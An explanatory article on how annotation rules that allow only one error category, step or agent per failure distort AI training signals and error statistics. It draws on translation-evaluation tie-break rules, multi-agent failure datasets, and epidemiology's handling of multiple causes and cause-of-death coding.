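# Forced Single-Cause Attribution in Error Labels for AI Feedback

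## How an error label becomes a training signal

Forced single attribution is a rule in an error-labelling scheme that allows only one category, step or responsible agent for each failure, even when several apply. Companies and researchers who build AI systems count error labels to find out what goes wrong most often, and they also train further models on them. A rule about how many causes an annotator may record can therefore affect how a model behaves several stages later.

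A model produces an output. An annotator reads it alongside a guideline, which defines the errors and explains how to record them, and enters a label. Someone then combines the labels of several annotators into one. The combined labels train a reward model, which learns from feedback to score outputs. Its scores are then used to train another model or to select among that model's outputs.

The annotator may be a person or a model. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the use of language models as judges to the cost of collecting human preferences. Like a person, a model depends on the form and the evidence it is given. In *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026), three language models each assigned one of seven failure modes to 150 failed runs, to check labels produced by fixed rules. No model ever chose either of the two modes defined by log flags,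 because the researchers had removed those flags from the runs beforehand. Off-the-shelf models also had trouble with fine distinctions in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026). When labeling whole debates between AI agents, they sometimes identified the broad category but did especially badly on the narrow ones.

### One hundred flawed replies

Suppose an online shop uses a language model to answer its customers, and annotators go through 100 flawed replies. They work from an error taxonomy, a fixed list of error categories with definitions, which here has two entries. An unsupported claim is a statement that the shop's policy documents do not back. A missed instruction is a failure to do something that the shop's standing instructions require. The example is invented, and its composition is this:

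| Faults in the reply | Number of replies |
|---|---|
| Unsupported claim only | 40 |
| Missed instruction only | 20 |
| Both | 40 |

So 80 replies contain an unsupported claim and 60 contain a missed instruction.

In one of the 40 replies with both errors, the model is answering a customer who asked whether she can return a kettle. The policy allows returns within 30 days, and the instructions require every reply about a return to ask for the order number. The model writes: "Yes, you can return the kettle within 60 days of delivery. Have a lovely day!" No document mentions 60 days, and the reply never asks for the order number. Fixing either error would leave the other in place, so these are co-occurring errors, meaning two distinct errors in the same output.

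The annotator's form looks like this:

> What is wrong with this reply? Tick one box only.
>
> ☐ Unsupported claim
>
> ☐ Missed instruction

An annotator who notices both faults can record only one. The tie-break rule is the instruction or habit that determines which one. A guideline may state the rule, for instance by asking for the more serious error. If it doesn't, annotators will choose in their own way, perhaps by ticking the error they noticed first or the one listed first. If this annotator ticks "unsupported claim", the saved entry will be identical to the entry for a reply whose only fault was an unsupported claim.

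This kind of labelling, with one category per item, is called single-label annotation. Multi-label annotation lets an item receive every category that applies, and would record both faults in the kettle reply. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction between a forced choice, where the rater selects a single option, and a response set, where the rater selects every reasonable option. An annotator has a response set in mind even when the form accepts only one option, and for the kettle reply that set contains both categories.

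A response set with two members does not always mean two errors. Guerdan and colleagues mostly address ambiguity, as when a rater could defend both "yes" and "no" to whether a comment is toxic. The same could happen at the shop if its instructions also included the line "state only what the policy page supports". The 60-day sentence would then be a single error that fits both definitions. A scheme that only lets annotators tick two boxes will mix such cases with replies that have two separate faults.

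Severity, meaning how bad an error is, should have its own field, as it has long had in translation evaluation. W3C's *MQM Terminology*, a working list of terms for the Multidimensional Quality Metrics framework, gives each error a type, a severity level (from neutral to critical, according to the effect on the text's usability) and a root cause. An error's type is therefore separate from its cause. The label "unsupported claim" describes what is wrong with the kettle reply, but not whether the model misread the policy page, never received it, or received an outdated copy.

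### Category, location and agent

The shop's form requires a single category. Other forms require a single location or a single responsible agent, and a designer can impose any of these limits without the others.

An error's location matters most when a model writes out its reasoning in steps. A process reward model scores each step of a solution, not only its result, so it needs step labels. One common method is to mark the first wrong step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), if the first error is at step j, every earlier step gets a plus, step j gets a minus, and the labelled sequence stops there. A solution with independent mistakes at steps 4 and 7 would get a minus at step 4 and no label at step 7. The paper's method needs no human step labels because it uses a language model's own probabilities to score each candidate position for the first error, but it still selects only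 one position per solution.

The third limit arises in systems where several AI agents share a task, such as one searching the web and another writing code. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had experts name the single agent mainly responsible for each failed run and the step where it went wrong. They looked for the earliest decisive error, meaning the first step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang, Yin and colleagues also report that in many runs more than one agent had made mistakes. The labels in *Aegis* (2025) instead list every faulty agent and the error modes each one showed.

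A labeling scheme can allow several error categories but only one location for the error. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), a study of how to debug multi-agent systems, annotators assigned every category that applied to a failed run and then chose one as primary. However, they had to name a single place in the run, the earliest point at which somebody could usefully have intervened. A dataset described as "multi-label" may therefore still allow only one entry for the step or the agent, because the term usually refers to the categories.

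### Several annotators, one label

Most projects have more than one annotator label each item, then reduce their answers to a single record. The simplest method is majority vote. Suppose three annotators read the kettle reply and all notice both faults, but two tick "unsupported claim" and one ticks "missed instruction". Majority vote keeps only "unsupported claim" and discards the third annotator's tick, which was the only record of the second fault in the data.

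Whether that deletion looks like a loss or like cleaning depends on what one takes disagreement to be. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat labelling as a form of measurement, in which the observed label is a true value plus error. For annotator i, item j and occasion t they write

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}$$

Here μ is the item's true label, β is the item's difficulty, ρ is the annotator's steady tendency, and σ is momentary noise, such as tiredness or distraction. The equation has room for only one true label, but the kettle reply has two. An annotator who read the reply correctly but always ticks the upper box when both apply would therefore appear to have a personal tendency, which the equation treats as a source of error. Chew and colleagues also offer a version in which the true label may differ between annotators.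 That suits matters of opinion, but the three annotators in the example agree on both faults and differ only in how they choose between them.

Other projects replace the vote with discussion or review. Zhang and colleagues had their experts discuss uncertain cases until everyone was persuaded. In *Repair or Resample?* a fourth annotator reviewed the first three annotators' work and could overrule any of it. The final categories differed from the first three annotators' combined set in 113 of 536 runs. Discussion and review can correct mistakes that a vote would keep, but they cannot add a second category to a record that has space for only one.

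### From the label to the reward

What happens next depends on how the developer turns labels into a reward, and here practice varies a good deal.

The most direct method gives each error category its own reward model. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) did this for long answers to factual questions in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. Annotators marked each stretch of text that contained an error and gave its category: irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text; incorrect or unverifiable facts; or missing information. The relevance model scored each part of a sentence and the factuality model each whole sentence, with +1 for no error and −1 for an error. The completeness model gave the whole answer one score. The researchers added the scores, weighted 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for factuality and 0.3 for completeness, and subtracted a penalty whenever the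 model in training drifted too far from its starting point.

The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model writes an answer, the reward models score it, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A shop that copied this design would train one detector for unsupported claims and one for missed instructions. If the second detector worked, replies that left out the order number would get less reward and become rarer over many rounds.

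The second detector, however, needs examples to learn from, and the kettle reply is one of them. The usual loss for a yes/no detector is

$$-\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

where p is the probability of an error that the detector predicts, and y is 1 if the label records the error and 0 if it records none. The single-choice form supplies neither value for the missed instruction. A developer who reads the empty box as "no error" sets y to 0, and training then pushes p down on a reply that does contain the error. A developer who treats the box as unanswered can leave the reply out of this detector's loss, and it pushes p in neither direction. Wu and colleagues faced a gap of the same kind. Their guideline told annotators not to look for factual errors in text that they had already marked as irrelevant, so the researchers computed no factuality loss on sentences that carried only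 the first label. They could do so because their own rule showed them where the gaps were. In the shop's file, any reply with one tick might be hiding a second fault, or might not.

A developer can also train the reward model on comparisons, with no error categories involved. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI built InstructGPT this way. Contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned scores that reproduced the rankings. In the standard formulation, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B is

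$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

so equal scores mean an even chance, and a lead of 2 points means about 88%. The contractors also answered eleven yes/no questions about individual outputs, among them whether the output contained a hallucination and whether it failed to follow the instruction. OpenAI used those answers to evaluate the models, while the reward model learned from the rankings alone. Under such an arrangement a forgotten tick distorts the evaluation and leaves the reward untouched. The second fault can still reach the reward by another path, since an annotator who ranks whole replies may well put the kettle reply below one with a single fault.

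Some rewards use error categories only to decide whether a solution is right or wrong. Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, had a language model build taxonomies of about 250 specific reasoning errors per subject and then check new solutions against them. A solution is marked incorrect if it matches any of these errors and correct otherwise. If the shop rewarded its model this way, the kettle reply would fail whether one fault or two was recorded.

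Error labels can influence training even when no reward model uses them, because people read the totals and decide what to work on. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) reports such a decision at the company T-Tech, where annotators gave each of 2,500 replies one primary failure. Classification errors were the largest single category, at 36.0%. Formatting errors and other breaches of instructions together made up 37.9%, and the team gave instruction following its own training run and reward. The totals were only part of the reason, since a program can check many instructions and misclassifications rarely offer such a clean signal. Still, the two shares differ by 1.9 percentage points, and each reply could count towards only one of them.

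The same missing tick for a second fault can mislead a detector, leave a reward unchanged, or influence which reward people build. For the shop, the question is under which forms, tie-break rules and rewards a model trained on these 100 replies would still fail to ask for the order number, when it would have learned to ask from complete labels.

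## Finding the rules that limit annotators to one error

The shop's form includes an explicit instruction to tick only one box. Such limits can be harder to find in published guidelines. Researchers may write in a paper's main text that annotators marked every error, but then restrict this in an appendix, a prompt for a labelling model or the code that merges the labels. Readers have to check all of these places to know what the labels can record.

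### One category per passage

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark the errors in news translations from English into German and from Chinese into English. They adapted Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), the framework that keeps an error's type apart from its severity. Their unit was the segment, which is one or more sentences long. Within a segment, the translators highlighted each faulty passage and gave it a category, such as mistranslation or grammar, and a severity. A major error may confuse or mislead the reader, a minor error is a noticeable imperfection, and "neutral" is for personal preferences that do not count as errors. Each label carries a penalty:

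| Label | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Non-translation (the whole segment is garbled) | 25 |
| Any other major error | 5 |
| Minor punctuation error | 0.1 |
| Any other minor error | 1 |
| Neutral remark | 0 |

A segment's score is the sum of its penalties, averaged over the three translators who rated it. It runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). Freitag and colleagues tried penalties from 1 to 10 for major errors and settled on 5, which best balanced a stable ranking of translation systems with the ability to tell the systems apart.

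As in multi-label annotation, the translators had to identify all errors and be as fine-grained as possible, so two mistranslated words in one sentence counted as two errors. But when several errors shared a passage, they had to record only the most severe one. If all were equally severe, they had to "choose the first matching category listed in the error typology", which starts with accuracy, followed by fluency, terminology and style. The paper's description of its method covers the scoring and the number of errors allowed, but this tie-break rule appears only in the annotator instructions, near the end of the appendix.

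The tie-break applies only to faults in the same words, so a segment can still collect several labels. The kettle reply would keep labels for both its faults under such a rule, because the 60-day claim and the missing request for an order number do not share any words. (For an omission, MQM annotators highlight the source text that the translation left out.)

Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2022), in *IndicMT Eval*, used the rule almost word for word for translations from English into five Indian languages.

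### What the order of the list decides

Suppose a translator renders "consideration" in a contract, where it means what each side gives in return, with a word for thoughtfulness. This is both a mistranslation, which is an accuracy error, and a wrong legal term, which is a terminology error. If both count as major, the annotator records only the mistranslation, because accuracy comes first in the list.

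Now take 60 faulty passages, again invented. Thirty contain only a mistranslation, ten contain only a terminology error, and in twenty both categories apply with equal severity. The totals depend on the list:

| Category | Accuracy listed first | Terminology listed first | Every category recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistranslation | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Terminology | 10 | 30 | 30 |

The translations and the annotators' judgements are the same in all three columns. A team that read the first column would probably leave terminology for later, while a team that read the second would give it equal priority. A stated order has an advantage over habit because two annotators who notice both errors will record the same one. It also makes the direction of the loss predictable, because categories low in the list lose labels to those above them.

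The order of the list mostly doesn't affect a segment's score, because every major error carries a 5-point penalty whatever its category. The score changes because the second error goes unrecorded, so a passage with two major errors loses 5 points instead of 10. Punctuation is an exception, because it is above grammar in the list but a minor punctuation error carries a tenth of the penalty for a minor grammar error. An annotator who finds both in one passage and follows the list down to the subcategories will deduct 0.1 points, when the grammar error alone would have led to a deduction of 1. The instructions illustrate the order only with the main categories, so some translators may have read it differently. Sai and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the punctuation category and weighting the remaining types of translation error equally.

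They also used five severity levels, which gives list order less influence. If two errors had severities drawn evenly at random, they would tie half the time on a scale of major and minor, but only a fifth of the time with five levels. Real severities are not random, but a finer scale will still produce fewer ties.

Some published findings depend on how these ties are broken. Sai and colleagues report that mistranslation was the most frequent error type in every language except Tamil. Mistranslation belongs to the group that takes priority in every tie with the others. The labels don't show how much this raised its count, because annotators didn't record the errors that lost the ties.

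In Freitag and colleagues' English-to-German comparison, the best machine system received 1.40 penalty points per segment for accuracy and 0.61 for fluency. A fluency error omitted in favor of an accuracy error cannot have been the more severe of the two. If each recorded error hid at most one other, fluency would match accuracy only if more than half of the accuracy penalty came from errors that each hid a fluency error with the same penalty. That seems unlikely, so accuracy was probably the bigger problem, though perhaps by a smaller margin than the figures suggest. For a small category such as terminology, omitting even a modest number of equally severe errors could change the total a great deal.

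### Caps and labels that exclude the rest

Freitag and colleagues allowed at most five errors per segment and told translators to keep the five most severe. A segment with eight minor style errors therefore receives 5 penalty points instead of 8. Because translators drop the least severe errors first, the cap removes the most errors from categories whose errors are usually minor. It probably had little effect in this study, because the machine translations averaged 2 to 3 penalty points per segment into German and 5 to 6 into English, and a single major error adds 5 points. Long segments may still have reached the limit. Translators marked errors in the source text separately, and these did not count towards the limit.

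The "Non-translation" label is a stronger restriction. Freitag and colleagues added it after a pilot run, for segments too garbled to identify individual errors. A translator who uses it marks the whole segment once and records nothing else. Five major mistranslations carry the same 25-point penalty as one Non-translation, but only the mistranslations add to the mistranslation count. That count can therefore fall when a system gets worse and its bad segments become unreadable.

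*IndicMT Eval* gives two different rules for the Non-translation label. In their description of the method, Sai and colleagues write that annotators also used it for segments with more than five severe errors. Under the guideline in their appendix, annotators use it only for translations that are garbled or unrelated to the source, and otherwise record the five most severe errors. A legible segment with six severe mistranslations would get no mistranslation labels under the first rule and five under the second. Sai and colleagues also removed one system's Gujarati translations before annotation because all of them were unintelligible, and spent that part of the budget on annotating human reference translations instead. The error counts for Gujarati therefore leave out that system's failures.

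### Schemes that admit several errors

Researchers who study AI agents have built schemes that let annotators record more than one error per run. An agent's run leaves a log, called a trace, made up of spans, each typically one call to a model or a tool. In *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), four annotators went through 148 traces span by span. For each error they recorded the span, one category, the evidence, a description and the impact, but they did not have to name a decisive error. They found 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace.

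That average is weak evidence of whether errors coincide, because a trace is long. The 148 traces contain 1,987 spans, of which 575 had at least one error. That is 0.42 errors per span, or 1.46 per faulty span. The second figure is the closest measure of how often one place needs several labels. A limit of one label per span would have kept 575 of the 841 errors, and a limit of one per trace would have kept 144, because annotators found no error in four traces.

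TRAIL also has a limit, at least in the prompt that Deshpande and colleagues gave the language models they tested on the dataset. They asked for an exhaustive list of errors, but told the models to mark only the first instance of an error in the trace, or the last instance if the error was "resource abuse", meaning excessive tool calls. Under this rule, a formatting mistake that recurs in six spans is reported once. (First-error labels for mathematical solutions are stricter still.) Deshpande and colleagues mention no such rule in their account of the human annotation, which leaves the dataset's most prominent result ambiguous. Formatting errors and failures to follow instructions make up 353 of the 841 errors, but these could be 353 occurrences or 353 distinct problems, some of them repeated many times.

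Annotators who are allowed to record several errors can still put them in the wrong place. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports that TRAIL's annotators sometimes marked the tool's span and sometimes the model's for related problems, and that some of their written reasons contradict the text they marked.

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) present MAST, a taxonomy of 14 ways a multi-agent system can fail. Each run is marked present or absent for every failure type, so a run can have more than one. According to the paper's conference abstract, the team developed the taxonomy from 150 traces and then built a dataset of more than 1,600. Stanford AIMS Lab's *MAST (Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy)* lists 1,242 of these labelled traces. OpenAI's o1 model labelled them, and its agreement with human experts, corrected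 for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect.

Fourteen yes/no answers allow 2¹⁴, or 16,384, different records for a run, compared with 14 for a form that accepts one failure mode. Annotators need no rule for choosing among several failure modes. Marking a mode "absent" also records an answer, whereas leaving a box empty on the shop's form does not. But the format does not show where a failure happened or how often, since a mode gets one "present" whether it occurs once in a run or ten times. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) later worked with colleagues at IBM to apply MAST to runs on IT-operations tasks, to obtain a profile of failures where the benchmark had supplied only a success rate.

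In *SketchJudge* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026), any limit on the number of error labels depends on an intermediate step. The dataset contains 1,015 hand-drawn answers to problems in geometry, physics, charts and flowcharts. Each of the 545 wrong answers has one or more error types from a taxonomy of 23. Three annotators first described the mistakes in their own words. The language model GPT-4o then matched each description to the taxonomy without seeing the drawing, and people checked the result. The paper's main text allows one or more types per description, but the prompt in the appendix requires "exactly one taxonomy label". If that prompt was used, the number of labels depended on how annotators divided up their descriptions.

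In one published example, a student left two steps out of a flowchart for an online login. The annotator described both in one sentence, and the record contains a single "missing step" label with an error count of 1. If the sentence had described two mistakes of different types, one label would have been lost unless a checker restored it. A drawing can still have several labels, as with a flowchart for a cash machine that has both a connection error and a shape error. Su and colleagues do not give the average number of labels per drawing, so it is hard to say how common multiple labels are.

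A missing label also distorts the test that the dataset is for. Su and colleagues score a model that grades drawings by comparing its set of error types, P, with the reference set, G:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|G \cap P|}{|G| + |P|}$$

If a drawing has two errors but the reference records only one, a model that finds both scores 2/3, while a model that reports only the recorded error scores 1.

### Reductions after annotation

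Developers often simplify labels before they use them. Fernandes, Deutsch and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Devil is in the Errors* that most automatic metrics trained on MQM data use only the final score and discard the marked passages and error categories. Segments with one major mistranslation or five minor style errors both score 5, so such a metric would learn the same target from each. Organisers of shared tasks on translation quality have also turned marked passages into tags on single words, normally for major errors only.

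Fernandes and colleagues asked a language model to list each error with its passage, severity and category. Their prompt contains no cap on the number of errors and no rule for overlapping errors. It does include sample annotations from human MQM ratings, and a model might learn an unwritten limit from them.

Another reduction turns errors into a verdict on a whole run. In *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents*, any error in a span counts against the entire trace. The paper's discussion section lists as a drawback that one formatting error can fail a long run even if it did not affect the reasoning.

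A developer who kept the original labels can undo all of these reductions, but can't recover an error that a translator left out because of the tie-break, since it was never recorded.

### A checklist for reading a guideline

A practical way to start is to take an item with two known faults and follow the instructions literally, from the form to the file that enters training. The second fault can disappear at any of these points:

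1. Unit of annotation. Find out what a label attaches to: a passage, a span, a reply or a whole run. The larger the unit, the more faults will compete for the same label.
2. Number of labels allowed. Look for wording such as "select one", "main error" or "best matches". Try the form as well, since a drop-down menu may accept one entry where the guideline permits several.
3. Tie-break. If severity decides, count the levels. If list order decides, note which categories stand at the top. If the guideline is silent, ask the annotators what they do.
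4. Exclusions. Look for a label that rules out all others, and for outputs that somebody removed before annotation began.
5. Caps. Count how many items have exactly the maximum number of labels. If there are many, the cap is probably hiding errors.
6. "Primary" fields. Check whether the other categories remain on file, as in *Repair or Resample?*, or nobody recorded them, as at T-Tech, and which field the published totals use.
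7. Later steps. Ask whether anyone took a majority vote, merged categories, or converted the labels to a single score or a pass/fail verdict, and ask for the file as it was before that.

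## How medicine records single and multiple causes

An annotation guideline sets how many causes an annotator may record. How much information a limit loses depends on how many causes the failures had, and medicine has useful experience with that question. Epidemiologists, who study how diseases arise and spread in populations, have worked out what it means for one case of a disease to have several causes. Statistics offices assign a single cause to each death, and some also keep the other conditions the doctor recorded, so anyone can see what the single cause leaves out.

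### How causes combine

Under the but-for test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define the cause of a case of disease in nearly the same way, as something that came before the disease and without which the disease would not have occurred, or would have occurred later, if other conditions were fixed.

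The online shop's model told a customer that she had 60 days to return a lamp, because the shop's search system had given it an outdated policy page. The model overlooked the page's expiry notice. It would have answered correctly if it had received a current page or read the notice carefully. Both the outdated page and the careless reading therefore pass the but-for test. They are jointly necessary, so the test gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

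The kettle reply, with its incorrect 60-day return period and its missing request for an order number, is a different case. Suppose a reviewer rejects any reply with at least one fault. If somebody fixes only one of the two faults, the reviewer will still reject the reply for the other. Neither fault passes the but-for test, so by that test the rejection has no cause, even though each fault was sufficient by itself.

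The philosopher David Lewis called two events redundant causes if either alone would have produced the outcome and the outcome would not have happened with neither. Gatto and Campbell (2010) quote his definition in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective* and separate over-determination, where two sets of causes are complete at the same moment, from pre-emption, where one is complete before the other. Rothman and Greenland's definition can handle pre-emption, because without the earlier cause the disease would have come later. It doesn't help with the kettle reply, where both faults are already there when the reviewer starts reading.

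Lewis's definition does suggest a remedy, which is to repair the faults together as well as separately:

| Repair A only | Repair B only | Repair both | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds | The failure needed both A and B |
| Succeeds | Fails | Succeeds | The failure needed A but not B |
| Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | The failure needed B but not A |
| Fails | Fails | Succeeds | A and B were each sufficient |
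| Fails | Fails | Fails | Something else was sufficient |

Two faults take three trials. Five faults would take 31, since there are 2⁵ − 1 combinations to repair, so nobody is likely to test long lists exhaustively. (Researchers who look for the decisive error in an agent's run apply the but-for test to one step at a time.)

The result also depends on the outcome under investigation. If the question is why the customer received the wrong return period, the missing order number is irrelevant and the kettle reply has no redundant causes. The redundancy appeared only because the outcome "the reviewer rejected the reply" combines two problems. Reviewers who label the cause of each error separately will therefore encounter redundant causes less often than those who label the cause of a whole reply's or run's failure.

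### Rothman's model and the 130% total

Early definitions of causation in epidemiology dealt with one cause at a time. *Educational note*, a short guide to types of causes, quotes Abraham Lilienfeld's 1957 definition, under which a factor causes a disease if reducing people's exposure to it makes the disease less frequent. In 1976 Kenneth Rothman proposed a model that starts from the whole mechanism that produces a disease.

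In this model, a sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, where "minimal" means that every condition is needed. Each condition in the set is a component cause. Epidemiologists often draw a sufficient cause as a pie and its component causes as slices. A disease can have several sufficient causes, and the same component cause can appear in more than one.

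Rothman and Greenland give the example of a broken hip. A head injury leaves someone with poor balance, and years later the person falls on an icy path. The shoes, the wind and the lack of a handrail may also have contributed. Ice is neither necessary nor sufficient for broken hips in general, since many people break a hip without ice and most people who walk on ice don't break anything. But the ice was necessary for this fall, and removing it, or any of the other causes that combined with it, would have prevented the fracture.

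The shares of failures that different repairs would prevent can therefore add up to more than 100%. Suppose the shop collects 100 wrong answers about return periods. Component A is an outdated policy page, and component B is careless reading by the model. Only some outdated pages carry an expiry notice.

| What the wrong answer needed | Answers | Prevented by removing A | Prevented by removing B |
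|---|---|---|---|
| A only: outdated page, no expiry notice | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| B only: current page, misread | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Both: outdated page, expiry notice overlooked | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 60 |

Removing A prevents 70% of the failures and removing B prevents 60%. These add up to 130% because the last 30 answers are counted twice. Removing both components prevents 70 + 60 − 30 = 100 failures.

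A single-cause table has to add up to 100%, so each of those 30 answers must go under one heading. If the tie-break rule favours the outdated page, the table shows 70 failures from the outdated page and 30 from careless reading. If it favours careless reading, the table shows 40 and 60. Under the first rule, a team would think careless reading accounts for 30% of the failures, although better reading alone would prevent 60% of them.

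The single-cause table, with 70 and 30, correctly gives the shop's gains from replacing the outdated pages first and then improving the model's reading. The table with 40 and 60 gives the gains for the opposite order. Either table gives the wrong gains for a team that makes the repairs in the other order, or that makes only the repair with the smaller number.

Rothman and Greenland make the same point with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, there are 12 cases per 100,000 person-years. The rate is 3 for drinkers who don't smoke, 4 for smokers who don't drink and 1 for people who do neither. If these differences are all causal, smoking accounts for 9 of the 12 cases, or 75%, and alcohol for 8 of the 12, or 67%. Removing both habits would prevent 11 cases. Since 9 and 8 add up to 17, which is 6 more than 11, at least 6 of the 12 cases must have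 needed both.

Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute over an unpublished paper from the US National Institutes of Health in the 1970s, which attributed as much as 40% of cancer to exposures at work. Some critics added up the shares due to smoking, diet, alcohol and other causes, and argued that much less than 40% remained for work. Rothman and Greenland reject that argument because one case can count towards several causes. The 40% may still have been too high, as many scientists thought, but subtraction could not show it. The same mistake is easy to make with error labels. If 60% of failures involve careless reading, the search system may still have contributed to more than 40%.

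A researcher also cannot always determine how much each of two necessary causes contributed to an effect. Some strains of fowl develop yellow shanks if they eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several strains sees the trait in only one and calls it genetic. Another farmer, who owns only the susceptible strain, feeds some birds yellow corn and others white, and blames the diet. The trait requires both the strain and the corn, but each farmer attributes it to the one that varies on their farm. Likewise, a developer who tests several models on the same outdated page will tend to blame the model, while one who tests a single model on several pages will tend to blame the page.

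A table can sum to 100% without forcing a choice between causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* (2023) proposes weights for classes of causal pies, so that a combination of exposures gets its own share. For the 100 wrong answers, the rows would be "A only" with 40, "B only" with 30 and "A and B together" with 30. The drawback is that ten components can require up to 1,023 rows.

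### When ticking every box overstates the gain

When causes are jointly necessary, each component's multi-label count equals the number of errors that repairing it would prevent. An annotator who ticks every component that contributed to each of the 100 wrong answers will tick A 70 times and B 60 times.

That match fails when causes are redundant. Complete labels for the shop's 100 flawed replies would show 80 unsupported claims and 60 missed instructions. But if the reviewer rejects a reply for any fault, eliminating every unsupported claim would make only 40 replies acceptable, those with no other fault, and eliminating every missed instruction would make only 20 acceptable. These shares add up to only 60% because the remaining 40 replies need both repairs.

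Two ticks on a form can mean that fixing either fault would have been enough, or that both needed fixing. A team that eliminated all unsupported claims and saw the pass rate rise by only half as much as the labels had suggested might wrongly conclude that the annotators had misidentified the faults.

Gatto and Campbell describe the same problem in studies of disease. Some people fall ill because of the exposure under study but would have fallen ill from something else before the study ended. A comparison with unexposed people can't reveal these cases, so it underestimates how often the exposure was a cause and may sometimes make a true cause look harmless.

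How common redundancy is depends partly on whether the mechanisms share components. In Gatto and Campbell's example, an exposed person completes one mechanism by acquiring one further condition, and a separate mechanism by acquiring two others. If each condition affects 40% of people independently, 6.4% will complete both mechanisms. If the second mechanism instead needs the same further condition as the first, plus one other, 16% will complete both. The mechanisms behind AI errors may well share components too. For instance, a long message with several questions could make a model more likely both to invent a policy and to forget an instruction.

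*Unraveling Causality* (2025), a review of methods in epidemiology, separates two questions. Counterfactual methods address what would happen if something changed, for example if the shop fixed the search system. Rothman's model addresses why an outcome happens. Error counts help more with explaining why errors happen than with predicting what a fix would change, although teams often use them to decide what to fix.

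### Choosing one underlying cause of death

When someone dies, a doctor normally fills in a certificate based on an international form. Part 1 has four lines for the chain of events that led to the death. The immediate cause is at the top, and each condition is due to the one on the line below. Part 2 is for other significant conditions that contributed. The World Health Organization's *ICD-11 Reference Guide*, the manual for the International Classification of Diseases, tells coders to assign a code to every condition on the certificate before they select one for the main statistics.

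They select the underlying cause, meaning the illness or injury that set off the chain of events ending in death. For accidents and violence, it is the circumstances that produced the fatal injury. Coders look for a starting point in this order:

1. If the certificate contains only one condition, take that.
2. If the doctor used only one line of Part 1, take the first condition on it.
3. If the doctor used several lines, take the first condition on the lowest line, provided that it could have caused everything above it.
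4. If it could not, start from the immediate cause and work downwards. On each line, take the first condition that could have caused the one already chosen.
5. If no chain leads to the immediate cause, take the immediate cause itself.

Coders can then replace this starting point in further steps. For example, they can replace pneumonia with HIV disease, which they treat as an obvious cause of it. In one of WHO's examples, the doctor attributes a heart attack to coronary atherosclerosis (narrowed heart arteries), which the doctor attributes in turn to generalised atherosclerosis. The generalised disease started the chain, but after two modifications the underlying cause is the heart attack. Coders therefore sometimes record a later link in the chain as the official underlying cause because it is more useful for public health.

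Like the translation guidelines that break ties by list order, the fourth step makes the result depend on the order in which conditions are written. WHO gives the example of a certificate with pneumonia on the top line, "hip fracture and heart failure" on the next, and "tripped on carpet, coronary atherosclerosis" on the lowest. Pneumonia can be due to a hip fracture, and a hip fracture can be due to tripping, so tripping on the carpet is the starting point. If the doctor reverses the order of the conditions on each of the lower two lines, the starting point is coronary atherosclerosis. Two coders who follow the rules will agree on each certificate, but two doctors may still list the same conditions in different orders.

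WHO warns in its guide that some instructions may look wrong from a purely medical perspective, but tells coders to follow them anyway. It asks countries that suspect an error to report it rather than correct it themselves, because a national correction would make their figures less comparable with those of other countries. *Cause of death*, a WHO web page on its mortality tools, traces the choice of the underlying cause for the main tables to an international conference in 1948. Software called DORIS can now apply the rules and show each step.

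There is a good case for recording a single cause. Statisticians can compare deaths from a disease across years or countries only if everyone resolves the same conflicts in the same way. Recording one cause per death also makes the categories add up to the number of deaths. The start of a causal chain is a sensible target for prevention, since stopping the chain there prevents everything that follows. But a shared rule doesn't correct errors that run in the same direction everywhere, so comparable figures can still be wrong.

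Unlike the shop's form, this arrangement doesn't make the doctor choose between conditions that both contributed, and the coder chooses only after coding them all. WHO wants the multiple causes recorded as well as the underlying one, partly because coders need the full set to apply the selection rules correctly. It also tells countries not to put lists or prompts into certification software, because these limit the range of diagnoses that doctors enter. A fixed set of tick boxes on an annotation form limits annotators in the same way. SketchJudge's annotators worked more like certifying doctors, describing mistakes in their own words before anyone matched the mistakes to a taxonomy.

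### What the other conditions add

Death records in the United States contain one underlying cause and up to twenty additional causes, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Deaths can therefore be counted by underlying cause alone or by any cause in the record, and the two counts can differ widely. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example. In CDC's *Multiple Cause of Death Public Use File Control Total Table 2023*, sepsis of unspecified type (code A41.9) is the underlying cause of 39,537 deaths, but it appears anywhere in the record for 218,120 deaths, or 5.5 times as many.

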